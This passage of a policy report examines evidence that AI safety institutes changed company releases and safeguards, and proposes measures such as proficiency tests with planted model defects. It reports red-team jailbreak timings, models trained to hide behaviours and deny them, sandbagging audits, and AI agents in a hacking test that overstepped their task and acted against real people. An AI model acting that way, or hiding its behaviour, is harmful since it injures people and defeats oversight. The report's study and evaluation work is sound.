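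Altman's remark is the best available evidence that a government test altered a release, but he did not say which changes OpenAI made or whether CAISI's tests prompted them. There is also no sign that testing lengthened the delay. At the start, Altman had told employees that he hoped for a wider release a "couple of weeks later", and it came 13 days after OpenAI announced the limited launch.

The third delay was Anthropic's own decision. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would hold back its newest model for six weeks because its classifiers were not good enough. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, does not list an institute's test among the company's reasons. A company can evidently delay a model without an institute's help, which makes it harder to credit an institute the next time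 a company delays one.

Companies may also have quietly delayed a launch by a few days to fix something an institute found. But a company that delays a model for safety has a good reason to say so, as Anthropic did, and naming a government tester would make its account more convincing. The lack of any announcement naming an institute is therefore weak evidence that institutes have not yet caused a long delay.

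### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best-known figure in favour of safety institutes comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute's experts tried to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading AI systems released six months apart. The first took them 10 minutes, because a publicly known method worked. The second took more than seven hours, because they had to invent a new method. The UK government described this as "roughly a 40-fold improvement" and said the time had increased from minutes to several hours "between model generations".

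The 40-fold difference, between ten minutes and seven hours, compares two systems that the institute does not name, and it does not say whether the same company made both. The institute also found large differences between systems released at about the same time. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some, while others resisted specialists for many hours. Part of the difference may therefore be between two companies, or between their priorities, rather than progress over six months.

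Luck could also have affected the times. If a lucky or unlucky start can make an attack three times as quick or as slow, the first system might normally take 30 minutes and the second 2 hours 20 minutes, a difference of less than fivefold. The second system would still be clearly better defended, but the number 40 is not reliable.

The finding also concerns one of the most heavily defended areas. Safeguards had improved much less against other kinds of misuse and on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

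Even if safeguards did improve 40-fold, institutes may have had little to do with it. The trends report credits new layers of protection at several companies, including safety training and real-time monitoring, and more work to find and fix universal jailbreaks. The institutes took part in the work on jailbreaks, but so did company staff and other outside testers. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing its biological safeguards across three campaigns, and Anthropic pays members of the public who report flaws.

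The institute did rule out one rival explanation, that safeguards get stronger automatically as models become more capable. It found that capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well systems resisted attack. It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort companies put into them, even though the institute would benefit from claiming more of the credit.

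The 42-fold improvement, from 10 minutes to seven hours, does not show how much each cause contributed. Suppose both systems came from one company. If its new monitoring alone would have raised the time to three and a half hours, the institute's reports then doubled it. If monitoring alone would have raised it to 6 hours 40 minutes, the reports added only 20 minutes.

Comparing areas that the institute tested with areas that it did not would not isolate the institute's effect. The institute did a lot of its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse, which is also where safeguards improved most. But the companies were themselves worried about biological weapons and put their own best defences there, so an evaluator who credited the institute with the difference would also be crediting it with the companies' work.

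A company and an institute could better measure what the institute adds by searching the same unreleased prototype separately for two weeks and then comparing their findings. Suppose the institute finds 12 weaknesses and the company's own testers find 9 of them. The institute has then added three, instead of the 12 it would probably report. No user would be at risk in the meantime, because the prototype is not yet on sale.

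Any improvement since then will be harder to attribute. Anthropic has let outside evaluators, including the non-profit METR, work inside the company with access to its models much like an employee's, and OpenAI announced similar arrangements in November 2026. California passed a law on the most advanced models in autumn 2025, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examined how the state was putting it into effect about a year later. Most of this came too late to explain the figures in the trends report. But if the UK institute's experts need 70 hours to defeat a system in 2027, the private evaluators and the lawmakers will have a reasonable claim to some of the credit.

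### What governments did with the findings

The clearest sign that a government has used an evaluation is a decision that depended on it. The best candidates for such decisions are those the American government made in June and July 2026. Before the wide release of GPT-5.6, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model, a source told Axios. If that is accurate, Lutnick was waiting for test results before deciding, and most institutes can't show that their work has had that much influence.

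The US government's decisions on Fable and Mythos do not seem to be based on careful testing. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes "recurring flip-flopping". The June order also cut off security experts in partner countries who were using the models for defence. An institute may do good technical work but have little influence over when ministers ask for it.

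American policy on testing has also changed, though security incidents explain this at least as well as CAISI's findings do. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing how well models can hack in August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. The White House still had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check whether it drew on CAISI's findings. In October the president's AI task force said that companies must report security incidents involving their models. CAISI may have contributed to that decision, but the summer's break-ins would probably have been enough to prompt it.

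The strongest claim about the UK is Beaumont's, that the institute's emergency exercises with national security officials "ensure that the UK is not caught off guard". He names no emergency plan that officials rewrote as a result, though there may be secret examples. The government could still let a parliamentary committee or the national auditor compare the plans from before and after an exercise and report whether anything important had changed.

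The evidence on procurement consists mostly of proposals for the future. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, propose that the institute help set the requirements for firms that test AI for the government, especially in critical infrastructure. They note that this would need a political decision to widen the institute's mandate. On standards, OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the company's testing partnerships with the two institutes as a foundation for practices that others could standardise, but this is also more a hope than a result.

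There is better evidence that the UK institute has influenced other institutes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software, and that similar bodies abroad often had British help when they started. But a government that copied the UK institute might have set up its own institute anyway, and the copy might not work.

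### What the UK department promises to evaluate

The UK institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which already has rules for evaluating its programmes. In its first evaluation strategy, DSIT (2025) expects to spend roughly 1 to 10 per cent of a programme's budget on evaluation, depending on the programme and how much people already know about it. Programmes with budgets of more than £40 million that need approval from the department's investment committee must have a steering group to challenge the evaluation. The department promises to list all its evaluations on a public register and to publish the reports promptly.

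The strategy acknowledges that this is difficult. The department tends to fund the proposals most likely to succeed, and usually only a few of them, which makes a fair comparison hard to find. Benefits can take decades to appear and often depend on other people's discoveries. All of this applies to the institute, which works with a handful of companies on mostly rare harms. The department says it will test new methods despite these difficulties.

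An independent evaluation of the institute under these rules would be much better evidence than anything the companies have written. Even the institute's admirers don't cite one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute "highly effective", but their evidence for the vulnerabilities it found is the department's own annual report, and their evidence for the spread of its tools is the institute's blog. The department and the institute may both be right, but neither is impartial about the institute's work.

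An evaluator would also have to count the harm that testing can do, because a tally of models tested would count even a harmful test as a success. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* reported that AI agents in one of the institute's hacking tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The institute had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools a real attacker would have. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. According to the report, most evaluation work could resume around 1 October.

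### The dispute over voluntary access

Sceptics doubt that an institute can matter for long if companies are free to ignore it. The UK institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, the first time it had done so, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Later that month, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had by then declined to submit a model twice within a month.

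The White House reversed its request after 17 days. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that American companies could again give the institute early access to their models without upsetting the administration, though they were not obliged to. A foreign government had interrupted the main work of the world's best-known safety institute by making a request, and it could do so again.

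Voluntary access may also distort what an institute finds. A company could withhold the models it is worried about, so the institute's records would show safety improving even if the worst models were never tested. An institute might also soften its criticism to avoid losing access, though there is no public evidence that the UK or US institute has done this. The long list of weaknesses that the companies themselves published suggests that both institutes were fairly tough, at least in private.

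Sceptics also point to changes in the institutes' purpose. The UK and US institutes both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025, and the UK institute describes its remit since then as clearer and more focused. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the UK institute to help build a British AI-testing industry, partly because that industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. This may be a good idea, but an institute could succeed at it without making any model safer. Each change of purpose also makes it easier to report whatever went well and forget what the institute set out to do.

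Defenders of voluntary testing reply that testers can get results without legal power, and the fixes companies have made support them. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in a day without being ordered to, because a flaw that lets strangers pose as its customers is bad for business. Voluntary testers may also get help that would be hard to require by law. OpenAI built special versions of its systems for the UK institute, and Anthropic was in touch with its government testers daily at critical times. A company under legal compulsion might do no more than hand over the model and answer the questions its lawyers said it had to.

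This reply is strongest when a fix is cheap or the company already wants it. Anthropic's decision to restructure its safeguards shows that advice can also lead to expensive engineering. But a long delay to an important model could cost far more, and there is no documented case of advice causing one. The closest test is the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks. The institute kept finding jailbreaks and OpenAI kept fixing them, but OpenAI launched the model while both still expected more.

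OpenAI voluntarily agreed to limit GPT-5.6, but it did so shortly after the government had effectively forced a competitor's models off the market, so it had good reason to take a request seriously. It is hard to tell how much this mattered, because a source told Axios that OpenAI was already cooperating with the administration before then. If the threat did matter, the changes that followed are evidence that advice works when backed by government power, not that it works alone.

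The export controls on Anthropic's models showed that government power has its own problems. The government acted on a finding from private companies, applied a blunt rule about nationality, and dropped it in less than three weeks. Giving technical experts a defined role in the decision might work better. According to Johnson, Amodei has suggested that Congress could let a federal centre decide when a pause in training is warranted. The centre's influence would then be much easier to observe, because its decision would determine whether a company had to pause.

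### How strong the evidence is for each claim

The table ranks the main claims by the strength of their evidence, strongest first. A claim ranks higher if somebody outside the institute made the change, if there is a specific record of it, and if other explanations are unlikely. The most important claim comes last because it has the weakest evidence.

| Claim | Best evidence | Main reason for doubt |
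|---|---|---|
| 1. CAISI's report led OpenAI to fix two flaws in ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI describes the flaws and a fix within one business day | Somebody else might have reported them soon afterwards |
| 2. The two institutes' tests led to stronger safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic | Both companies describe particular changes, including Anthropic's redesign | The companies chose what to publish, and many other people were testing too |
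| 3. The UK institute's tests closed some ways round GPT-5.6's safeguards before launch | Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card | The institute expected to find similar ones |
| 4. UK help and free software strengthened institutes elsewhere | Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several use the software | Other countries might have managed without it |
| 5. CAISI's tests affected the release of GPT-5.6 and the return of Fable 5 | The tests came before both, and Altman spoke of "many changes" | Nobody has published which findings mattered, and the White House denies that it gave OpenAI approval |
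| 6. Institutes made leading safeguards about 40 times harder to defeat | The UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two systems | The comparison is too small, and the institute itself mostly credits the companies |
| 7. The UK institute's exercises prepared the government for a crisis | Beaumont's description | He names no plan or decision that changed |
| 8. Fewer people have come to harm because of the institutes | None that measures harm directly | Companies fixed real weaknesses, but nobody knows whether criminals would have used them |

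A little new information could greatly strengthen or weaken the fifth claim. If OpenAI published a dated list of the changes it made to GPT-5.6 between 26 June and 9 July, with the test result that prompted each, readers could see whether CAISI had altered an important release or had mainly confirmed that it was ready.

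## Outcome measures that would be hard to fake

OpenAI could not easily invent such a list, because CAISI knows what it reported and when. Few of the records funders now collect can be checked this way. A measure is hard to fake when the easiest way to score well on it is to become able to do the work. No measure fully meets that standard, but several come much closer than attendance figures.

### Eight measures

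The baseline in the table is the level before the programme, or the nearest substitute.

| Measure | Definition | Data source | Baseline | Who collects it | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes: proficiency test | Share of planted defects found, and share of sound models wrongly flagged | The institute's reports, compared with sealed answers | A similar test before the programme | An organiser with no stake in the result | Get hold of the answers, or use only the best staff |
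| Institutes: unaided repeat | Whether staff can rerun a past joint evaluation on a newer model without their former partners | Code, logs and results | What the institute ran in the original exercise | Another institute, which reruns a sample | Hire a contractor |
| Institutes: finding-to-change log | Share of findings that led somebody to change a product, rule or decision within a fixed time | Dated findings, replies and retests | The previous year's findings | The institute, with an auditor checking a random sample | Report easy problems |
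| Institutes: survival | Evaluations completed two years after outside money ends | Budgets, payroll and evaluation records | The last year of the grant | The national auditor | Find another donor, or keep the office and stop the work |
| Training: observed work | Whether an official can carry out a real evaluation in their own job | An expert's notes on a randomly chosen case | A task observed before the course | An expert who did not teach the course | Steer the expert towards an easy case |
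| Training: retention | Share of everyone trained who still does relevant government work a year later | Employers' records and short interviews | Turnover among similar officials | The funder | Count people who kept only the job title |
| Policy advice: enforcement | Orders or penalties that changed what a company does | Published decisions and follow-up checks | The three years before the policy | The national auditor | Issue many trivial fines |
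| Policy advice: unannounced drill | Time taken to notice, report and contain a simulated AI incident | A timed log | A first drill before the advice | A team outside the ministry | Get a tip-off |

Other fields already use some of these measures. Laboratories take proficiency tests, hospitals have run unannounced drills, public auditors log what happens to their recommendations, and many employers track retention. In AI, the World Internet Conference already gives countries credit for enforcement. The unaided repeat and the survival measure follow from conditions that Adan and colleagues set for independent evaluation, although they do not propose either as a measure for funders. Observed work extends the idea behind the visiting tax auditors. The AI versions of the test, the log and the drill are adaptations, and it appears that nobody has yet used them to judge a capacity-building programme.

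### How laboratories check one another

A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water can slowly become less accurate without noticing. Internal audits alone cannot detect this, according to *Proficiency Testing* by VSL, the Dutch national measurement institute. The international standard for testing laboratories therefore requires them to take part in proficiency tests or similar comparisons. In a typical test, an organiser sends every laboratory the same sample, and each reports its result without knowing the right answer. The organisers must also meet a competence standard, ISO/IEC 17043, set out in *Conformity assessment* (2023).

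The usual score is:

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / standard deviation for the test

The assigned value is the answer the organiser treats as correct, and the standard deviation measures how much results may reasonably differ from it. Suppose the assigned value is 10 micrograms of lead per litre and the standard deviation is 0.5. A laboratory that reports 10.6 gets a z-score of 1.2, one that reports 11.2 gets 2.4, and one that reports 8.2 gets −3.6. *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet from Eurachem, a European network of chemists, gives the conventional thresholds. A score within 2 of zero is acceptable, a score 3 or more from zero is unacceptable, and anything in between is a warning.

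The organiser may also be unsure of the right answer. If that uncertainty exceeds 0.3 times the standard deviation, Eurachem advises including it in the score. In the example, an uncertainty of 0.4 raises the divisor from 0.5 to √(0.5² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.64. The laboratory that reported 11.2 then scores 1.9 instead of 2.4, so its result is acceptable.

Safety institutes could use the same arithmetic whenever a test produces a number. Suppose the organiser establishes, after many careful runs, that a model can complete 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and allows a standard deviation of 5 points. An institute that reports 45 per cent has a z-score of −3 and probably does not know how to get the model's best performance.

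Using the participants' average as the assigned value, as laboratories sometimes do, would be a mistake. If most institutes made similar errors, the average might also be 45 per cent, and an institute that reported 45 per cent would get a perfect score of 0.

A shared test would also help with a complaint from OpenAI and Anthropic that the British and American institutes use different methods, as reported in Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. If both institutes got close to the right answer on the same model, the difference in methods would matter less.

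### Why ten planted defects are too few

Evaluators often have to judge whether a model has a problem rather than report a number. ISO's statistical standard for proficiency testing also covers results of this kind. The organiser needs models with known defects, which researchers already know how to make. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country. They also trained the models to deny these behaviours when asked.

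Suppose an institute examines ten such models before a training course and finds four of the defects. After the course, it examines ten different models and finds seven. The rise in its detection rate from 40 to 70 per cent would look impressive in an annual report.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the course made no difference. The institute found 11 defects in 20 attempts, and if the course had no effect, every way of dividing those attempts into two rounds of ten is equally likely. There are 184,756 ways to do so, and in 68,332 of them one round has four defects or fewer. The two-sided p-value, which counts gaps in both directions, is therefore 68,332 / 184,756, or about 0.37.

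If the institute found 16 of 40 defects before the course and 28 of 40 afterwards, the percentages would still be 40% and 70%, but the p-value would be about 0.013, so luck would be a poor explanation. The funder would still need a comparison group to find out whether the course caused the improvement.

The two sets of defects also have to be equally hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in models and had an AI agent question the models to find them. With its best tool, the agent identified more than 80 per cent of the behaviours that models had learned from written descriptions, but it did much worse on those learned from example conversations. If the second round happened to include more of the easy kind, any course would look good. To prevent this, the organiser could prepare all 80 defects first and draw lots to decide which 40 to use before the course and which 40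 after.

The 80 should also differ from one another. An institute that learned to recognise one of the 14 behaviours could find it in four of the 56 models, which would be closer to one discovery than four.

Better software could produce the same improvement as better staff. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts when it could only chat with a model, and in 58 per cent with the best tool. An institute that downloaded such a tool between the two rounds might improve nearly as much as the one in the example without learning anything from the course. To judge the course, a funder could ask the institute to use the same tools in both rounds.

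Keeping the answers secret is hard. In *CrossAudit* (2026), researchers planted defects for AI auditors to find and published a digital fingerprint of the answers beforehand, so that nobody could change them later without being noticed. But the researchers exposed the answers by mistake, and anyone could also have worked them out from the project's public code, so they withdrew their claim that the test was blind. The models in *AuditBench* are public too, so an organiser would have to make new ones. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a new American programme that tests volunteers' models on data the volunteers cannot access. The programme tests models rather than evaluators, but an organiser could store defective models in a similar way.

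### False alarms and missing answers

An institute could find every planted defect by declaring every model defective. The organiser therefore has to include sound models and count how many the institute wrongly flags.

Suppose the organiser adds 40 sound models to each round of the larger test:

| | Defective models flagged (of 40) | Sound models flagged (of 40) | Difference in rates |
|---|---|---|---|
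| Before the course | 16 | 4 | 40% − 10% = 30 points |
| After the course | 28 | 20 | 70% − 50% = 20 points |

After the course, the institute finds many more defects but is worse at telling defective models from sound ones. The course may have mainly taught the institute's staff to be suspicious.

This matters more in practice than in the test, because seriously defective models are probably a minority. If 5 models in 100 are defective, the institute would flag about 11 or 12 at its old rates, including two that are defective. At its new rates it would flag 51, including three or four that are defective, and a minister would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

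Even experts can wrongly suspect sound models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, describe a blind test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* in which a team of evaluators at first suspected all three of the sound models. *AuditBench*, by contrast, contains no sound models, and its agent could make ten guesses about each model and succeed if any of them was right. That design is reasonable for comparing tools, but it would overstate an institute's ability.

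The organiser also has to count the times an institute gives no answer, because an institute could otherwise avoid errors by never committing to one. The Houston Forensic Science Center mixes invented cases in with its examiners' real ones without telling them which are which. CSAFE, an American research centre on forensic statistics, reports that firearms examiners called the result inconclusive in 74 per cent of such cases when a particular gun had not fired the bullet or cartridge, and in 31 per cent when it had. "Inconclusive" can also be the honest answer, so the organiser should publish these results separately instead of marking them wrong.

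Forensic Resources' *The Blind Leading the Blind* explains that Houston hides its tests because people behave differently when they know they are being watched, so open tests are a poor guide to everyday accuracy. An institute that tests a few well-known models a year would easily notice an unfamiliar one. But a company that already sends the institute several prototypes could include one with a known flaw and tell only the test's organiser.

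### Repeating a test and outlasting the grant

A good score shows that an institute can find defects in models it is given. The unaided repeat shows whether it can also obtain a model, set up the test and run it. In the repeat, the institute should be free to use free software and rented computers, as even the best institutes do, but it should not get help from the people who ran the original exercise or need their permission. The outside checker could choose one change to the test on the day and watch the staff make it, so that a hired contractor would be less useful.

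Whether projects survive after their funding ends is worth measuring because so much of this work stops at that point. All 12 African projects that Adan and colleagues studied ran on time-limited grants, credits or partnerships. None had a documented lasting arrangement that combined its own computing power, a permanent team and a mandate of several years. Kenya's safety institute had the team and the mandate, but no documented computing power of its own.

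It is better for a funder to count the evaluations that an institute's staff or their successors complete with domestic money, even if they now work elsewhere, than to treat the institute's survival as proof of success. An institute that only looks functional can survive for decades, as the development cases showed, and a good one may close because a regulator has taken over its staff and work.

### A log from finding to change

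The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has kept such a record for years. It has made more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations since 2010, and agencies had implemented about 84 per cent of them by August 2025, according to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report 2025* (2026).

According to a GAO letter quoted by NASA Watch (2026), agencies across the government had implemented 77 per cent of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, and NASA had implemented 72 per cent. These figures are fairer because every recommendation counted has had the same amount of time. Without a fixed period, an auditor who made many new recommendations in December would appear less effective by January.

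The same letter shows why a log should also record how serious each finding is. NASA's 72 per cent is respectable, but the agency implemented none of GAO's priority recommendations in the year before the letter. Someone other than the institute should grade each finding before the company replies. Otherwise, an institute could raise its rate by reporting trivial problems that are easy to fix.

Acting on a recommendation does not always solve the problem. The bureau that runs schools for Native American children had addressed 28 of GAO's 38 recommendations, yet GAO still saw underlying problems that kept it from serving its students well. A safety institute can check whether a fix worked more easily than most auditors can, by attacking the repaired model again. The log should have a column for the retest result.

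An institute should also record whether the company already knew about each flaw. This evidence would be easy to collect and would help show what would have happened without the institute. After a series of events at which British government teams used AI to look for flaws in their own systems, officials reported 407 findings. The teams had fixed all the critical and high-risk weaknesses that an attacker could have exploited, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*. They had already known about some of the flaws and protected against them.

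### What trained officials do a year later

An expert could watch an official who took the course carry out an evaluation about six months later, in the official's own office and on the computers normally used there. A classroom exam would miss the common problem that the office has no access to a model. If watching is impractical, the expert could pick one of the official's past evaluations at random and ask the official to reproduce part of it.

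Retention is cheaper to measure. GAO already reports its own retention rate, with and without retirements, as two of seven measures of how well it manages its staff. The funder of a training course should count everyone who started, because those who answer a follow-up survey are likely to be the ones who stayed. If 15 of 20 trained officials are still in government after a year but only 6 of them evaluate models, the useful figure is 6 of 20.

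Retention is informative mainly alongside observations of graduates' work. Low retention in government can be a sign that the course was good, since officials who can evaluate models will get better offers from companies. In that case, raising government pay would be more useful than changing the course. High retention might mean that nobody else wanted to hire the graduates.

### Enforcement and unannounced drills

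A new AI policy may give a regulator very little to enforce. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions and found that 90 provided for self-assessment and 30 allowed for an independent third party, with some offering a choice. A regulator can look busy by collecting self-assessment forms, so the measure should count only decisions that changed what a company does. Nigeria's AI bill would provide useful data by requiring a minister to report on compliance every year.

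A fall in enforcement can be a good sign, because companies may start to obey a regulator they fear. Suppose a regulator inspects 50 randomly chosen companies, finds 20 breaking the rules and issues 20 orders. Three years later it inspects another random 50, finds 5 offenders and issues 5 orders. Its orders have fallen by three-quarters, but the inspections show that compliance has risen from 60 to 90 per cent. A funder who paid per order would cut the regulator's budget despite this improvement.

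Drills can show whether people would follow an emergency plan. Between December 2015 and May 2016, people posing as patients went to emergency departments in New York with symptoms and travel histories that suggested measles or MERS, a dangerous respiratory disease. Observers timed how long staff took to mask and isolate them, according to the CDC, the US public health agency. *Mystery Drills Reveal ER Care Standard* reports that staff did both in 78 per cent of the 95 drills, but 39 per cent of the 49 hospitals failed at least one drill.

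An AI version of the drill could begin with a call to a ministry's ordinary contact number, reporting that a hospital's AI system was giving patients the wrong doses. The organisers would time how long it took to reach somebody with authority, contact the supplier and decide whether to suspend the system. A few senior officials would need to know, so they could stop the drill in a real emergency. The organisers could choose a random day in a six-month period to make a tip-off less useful. They should publish how the drill went, because the pandemic studies found no clear benefit from merely having practised a plan.

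### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. People change their behaviour to raise the number, which makes it a less accurate measure of what it was meant to track.

Institutes could also game tests that use planted defects. If funding depended on finding the defects, institutes would practise on artificially altered models and might become very good at spotting the traces that alteration leaves. Their scores could rise from 40 to 70 per cent while they got no better at finding accidental flaws.

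The organiser can limit this by changing how it plants defects each time, though scores from different years then become harder to compare. The funder can also keep one measure that affects nobody's budget. If an institute's test scores rise sharply while its log shows no increase in serious findings, the funder has reason to suspect that the institute is preparing for the test and neglecting its regular work.

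Goodhart's law is a weaker objection to a measure when preparing for it resembles the real work. An institute that spends a month preparing to find a varied set of hidden defects is practising something close to its job, whereas a government that writes a strategy to improve its index score gains only the strategy. All the measures in the table will get worse once institutions try to score well on them, but most should still be more informative than a count of documents.

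### Secrecy, cost and harm that nobody sees

Safety institutes cannot publish a list of ways to defeat a popular model's safeguards, but they could publish totals, such as the number of serious findings and the share that companies fixed within 90 days, and let an auditor with security clearance check a sample. Similarly, GAO reports a saving of $4 billion on a classified weapons or defence programme without naming the programme. Safety institutes work with so few companies that even totals might reveal whose model had the most flaws, so they may need to publish the totals some months late.

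Staff time is a harder problem, mainly because skilled people are scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that organisations specialising in safety evaluations of the most advanced AI probably employ only a few hundred people full-time for that work. If an institute spends one working day on each of the 80 models in the test and takes the test twice a year, it uses 160 working days. That is about 7 per cent of the time of ten evaluators who each work 220 days a year, which is within the 1 to 10 per cent of a programme's budget that the UK science department expects to spend on evaluation. For an institute with two evaluators, it would be 36 per cent, which is far too much.

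A small institute could instead examine ten models every three months and publish a result only once it had examined enough of them. It should probably not attempt all four institute measures. The log takes the least extra work, because a well-run institute has to keep most of the information anyway.

Some of an institute's best work may go unrecorded, because a company that expects a tough test might fix its model beforehand, leaving no finding to log. Planted defects partly solve this, because the organiser knows what was there to find. Prevention can sometimes be recorded too. After Congress followed a GAO recommendation and let the US Treasury use full death records for three years, the Treasury counted $109 million in payment errors that it identified, prevented or recovered in 2024. An AI company could similarly count later attempts to exploit each weakness it has fixed, without alerting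 the people who try. If there were no attempts, the fix probably protected few people. Several hundred would be the best evidence yet that an institute had prevented real harm.

### Paying for results

A funder could go further and pay only for results, as in the Cash on Delivery arrangement that Pritchett and colleagues favour. In 2010, Britain and Ethiopia began the first scheme inspired by it, according to *Outcome-Based Aid* from the Center for Global Development, a think tank that promotes the idea. Britain paid a small sum for each extra pupil who completed lower secondary school and took a test.

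The best case for paying for confirmed results is that ordinary aid is so burdensome. *Can aid create incentives for politicians in developing countries?* argues that most governments already want better schools and clinics and lack only the money. Donors attach conditions, milestones and reports to that money because they have to show taxpayers that it achieved something. If they paid for a confirmed result instead, they could drop most of the paperwork.

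Devex's *How results-based financing failed to live up to the hype* reports that many donors could not give up enough control, for political or bureaucratic reasons, and so removed the main benefits of results-based financing. Clist (2018) found that "small" schemes, which keep the extra costs low, had mixed results, and that nobody had tried a "big" one, which would give recipients full freedom. Schemes in between did worse than ordinary aid. Oxfam's blog post *Payment by Results* makes a similar argument and adds that many projects were too short and that some measures were too complicated for the people whose behaviour they were supposed to change.

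In a later programme in Ethiopia, many of the targets fell short of the goals of the government's own education reforms, according to researchers who interviewed 72 donors and officials (University of Cambridge, *Poorly conceived payment-on-results funding threatens to undermine education aid*). This fits the tendency of World Bank borrowers to choose targets they are sure to meet.

Supporters can reply that the Center for Global Development reviewed a few such agreements and found no accusations of corruption, no sign that governments had distorted their spending and no costly checking. But the Center also calls Cash on Delivery "largely untested", so neither side has much evidence about the full version.

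Another problem with paying young safety institutes by results is that a good institute can easily fail a small test through bad luck. Suppose a funder pays any institute that finds at least 7 of 10 planted defects. An institute that finds 80 per cent of defects on average would miss the payment about 12 per cent of the time, and one that finds only 50 per cent would get it 17 per cent of the time. If the funder required 28 of 40 instead, these figures would fall to about 4 per cent and less than 1 per cent. The larger test is much fairer, but an institute that can't yet find half the defects would still lose the money it needs to improve.

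It would be better to pay institutes for taking the test and publishing the result, whatever it is, at least for the first few rounds. The organisers of Houston's blind tests took this view. One of their leaders said the goal "isn't to trip people up" but to challenge the whole system (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2015). The funder could then use a bad score to decide where to send help.

### Keeping up with new models

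Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. An evaluator who began a three-year study of a training course that October would report in late 2029, when the models used in the course's exercises would be long out of date. The evaluator might find that the course had worked very well, but it would no longer be taught in that form.

The ability to find flaws lasts longer than any particular exercise, so the measures should test that ability on whatever models are current. An institute could take a proficiency test every six months, with new defects in recent models. But newer models may hide their flaws better, and a falling score would then not mean that the institute had got worse. To separate the two, the organiser could give each test to an experienced reference team as well:

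| | Institute | Reference team |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | 28 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Autumn | 24 of 40 | 16 of 40 |

In this invented example, the institute's score fell by four, but the reference team's fell by eight. The autumn test was probably harder, and the institute seems to have kept up better than the experts. (With 40 defects in each test, luck could also account for a difference of this size, so the organiser should wait for another round or two before drawing conclusions.)

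The log can produce results even faster, because a company may fix a flaw within days. Retention and survival take years to measure whatever happens to the technology, and a three-year evaluation is still a sensible way to study them. A funder deciding whether to renew a course next spring should use the quick measures and leave the slow ones to a later report.

### Whether funders should share measures

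In the 2025 financing report, the United Nations suggests a platform to help funders coordinate. It says the platform could develop standard metrics for many funders and projects, carry out impartial evaluations, and advise on which proposals are likely to work.

Sharing a test among funders is a good idea, partly because it could solve the problem of small numbers. Suppose a funder finds two similar regulators and tosses a coin to decide which to train. Even if the course is useless, the trained regulator has an even chance of doing better on a later test, so the funder learns very little. But if five funders each do this with a useless course, the chance that the trained regulator does better in all five pairs is only (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent. The funders would have to agree on the test in advance and publish every result. Sharing would also spread the cost of making new defects for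 the test, and a ministry with four donors would not have to fill in four different reports.

Funders might all start counting the same wrong things. For example, the report suggests that creditors could cancel a country's debts in return for investment in AI, and that milestones might include training a specified number of AI professionals or developing a national strategy by a certain date. These milestones are outputs rather than outcomes, and a platform that made them standard would make it harder for any one funder to ask for something better.

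The report also offers adopted strategies as proof that training works. It states that over 87 per cent of graduates from a German programme that teaches officials about AI governance "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". But a country has only one national strategy, so a percentage of graduates does not show how many countries were involved. If 35 of 40 graduates came from two ministries that were already about to carry out a strategy, the figure would be 87.5 per cent. The report does not define "implemented" or give a comparison with countries that sent nobody.

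Funders should begin by sharing a few definitions and one or two measures, such as a proficiency test for institutes and a count of trained officials who still evaluate models a year later. Each funder could add measures that suit its own projects. This would also make gaming harder, because an institute would not know which measure its next funder would care about most.

They would still have to decide who runs the tests. UN agencies provide much of the training and would compete for the platform's approval, so a UN body would often be judging its colleagues. An organiser that neither teaches the courses nor pays for them would be a better choice, and laboratories already have a standard for judging whether such an organiser is competent. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports that Singapore has proposed eventually creating an accreditation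 system. Any such system would need a way to tell good evaluators from bad ones.
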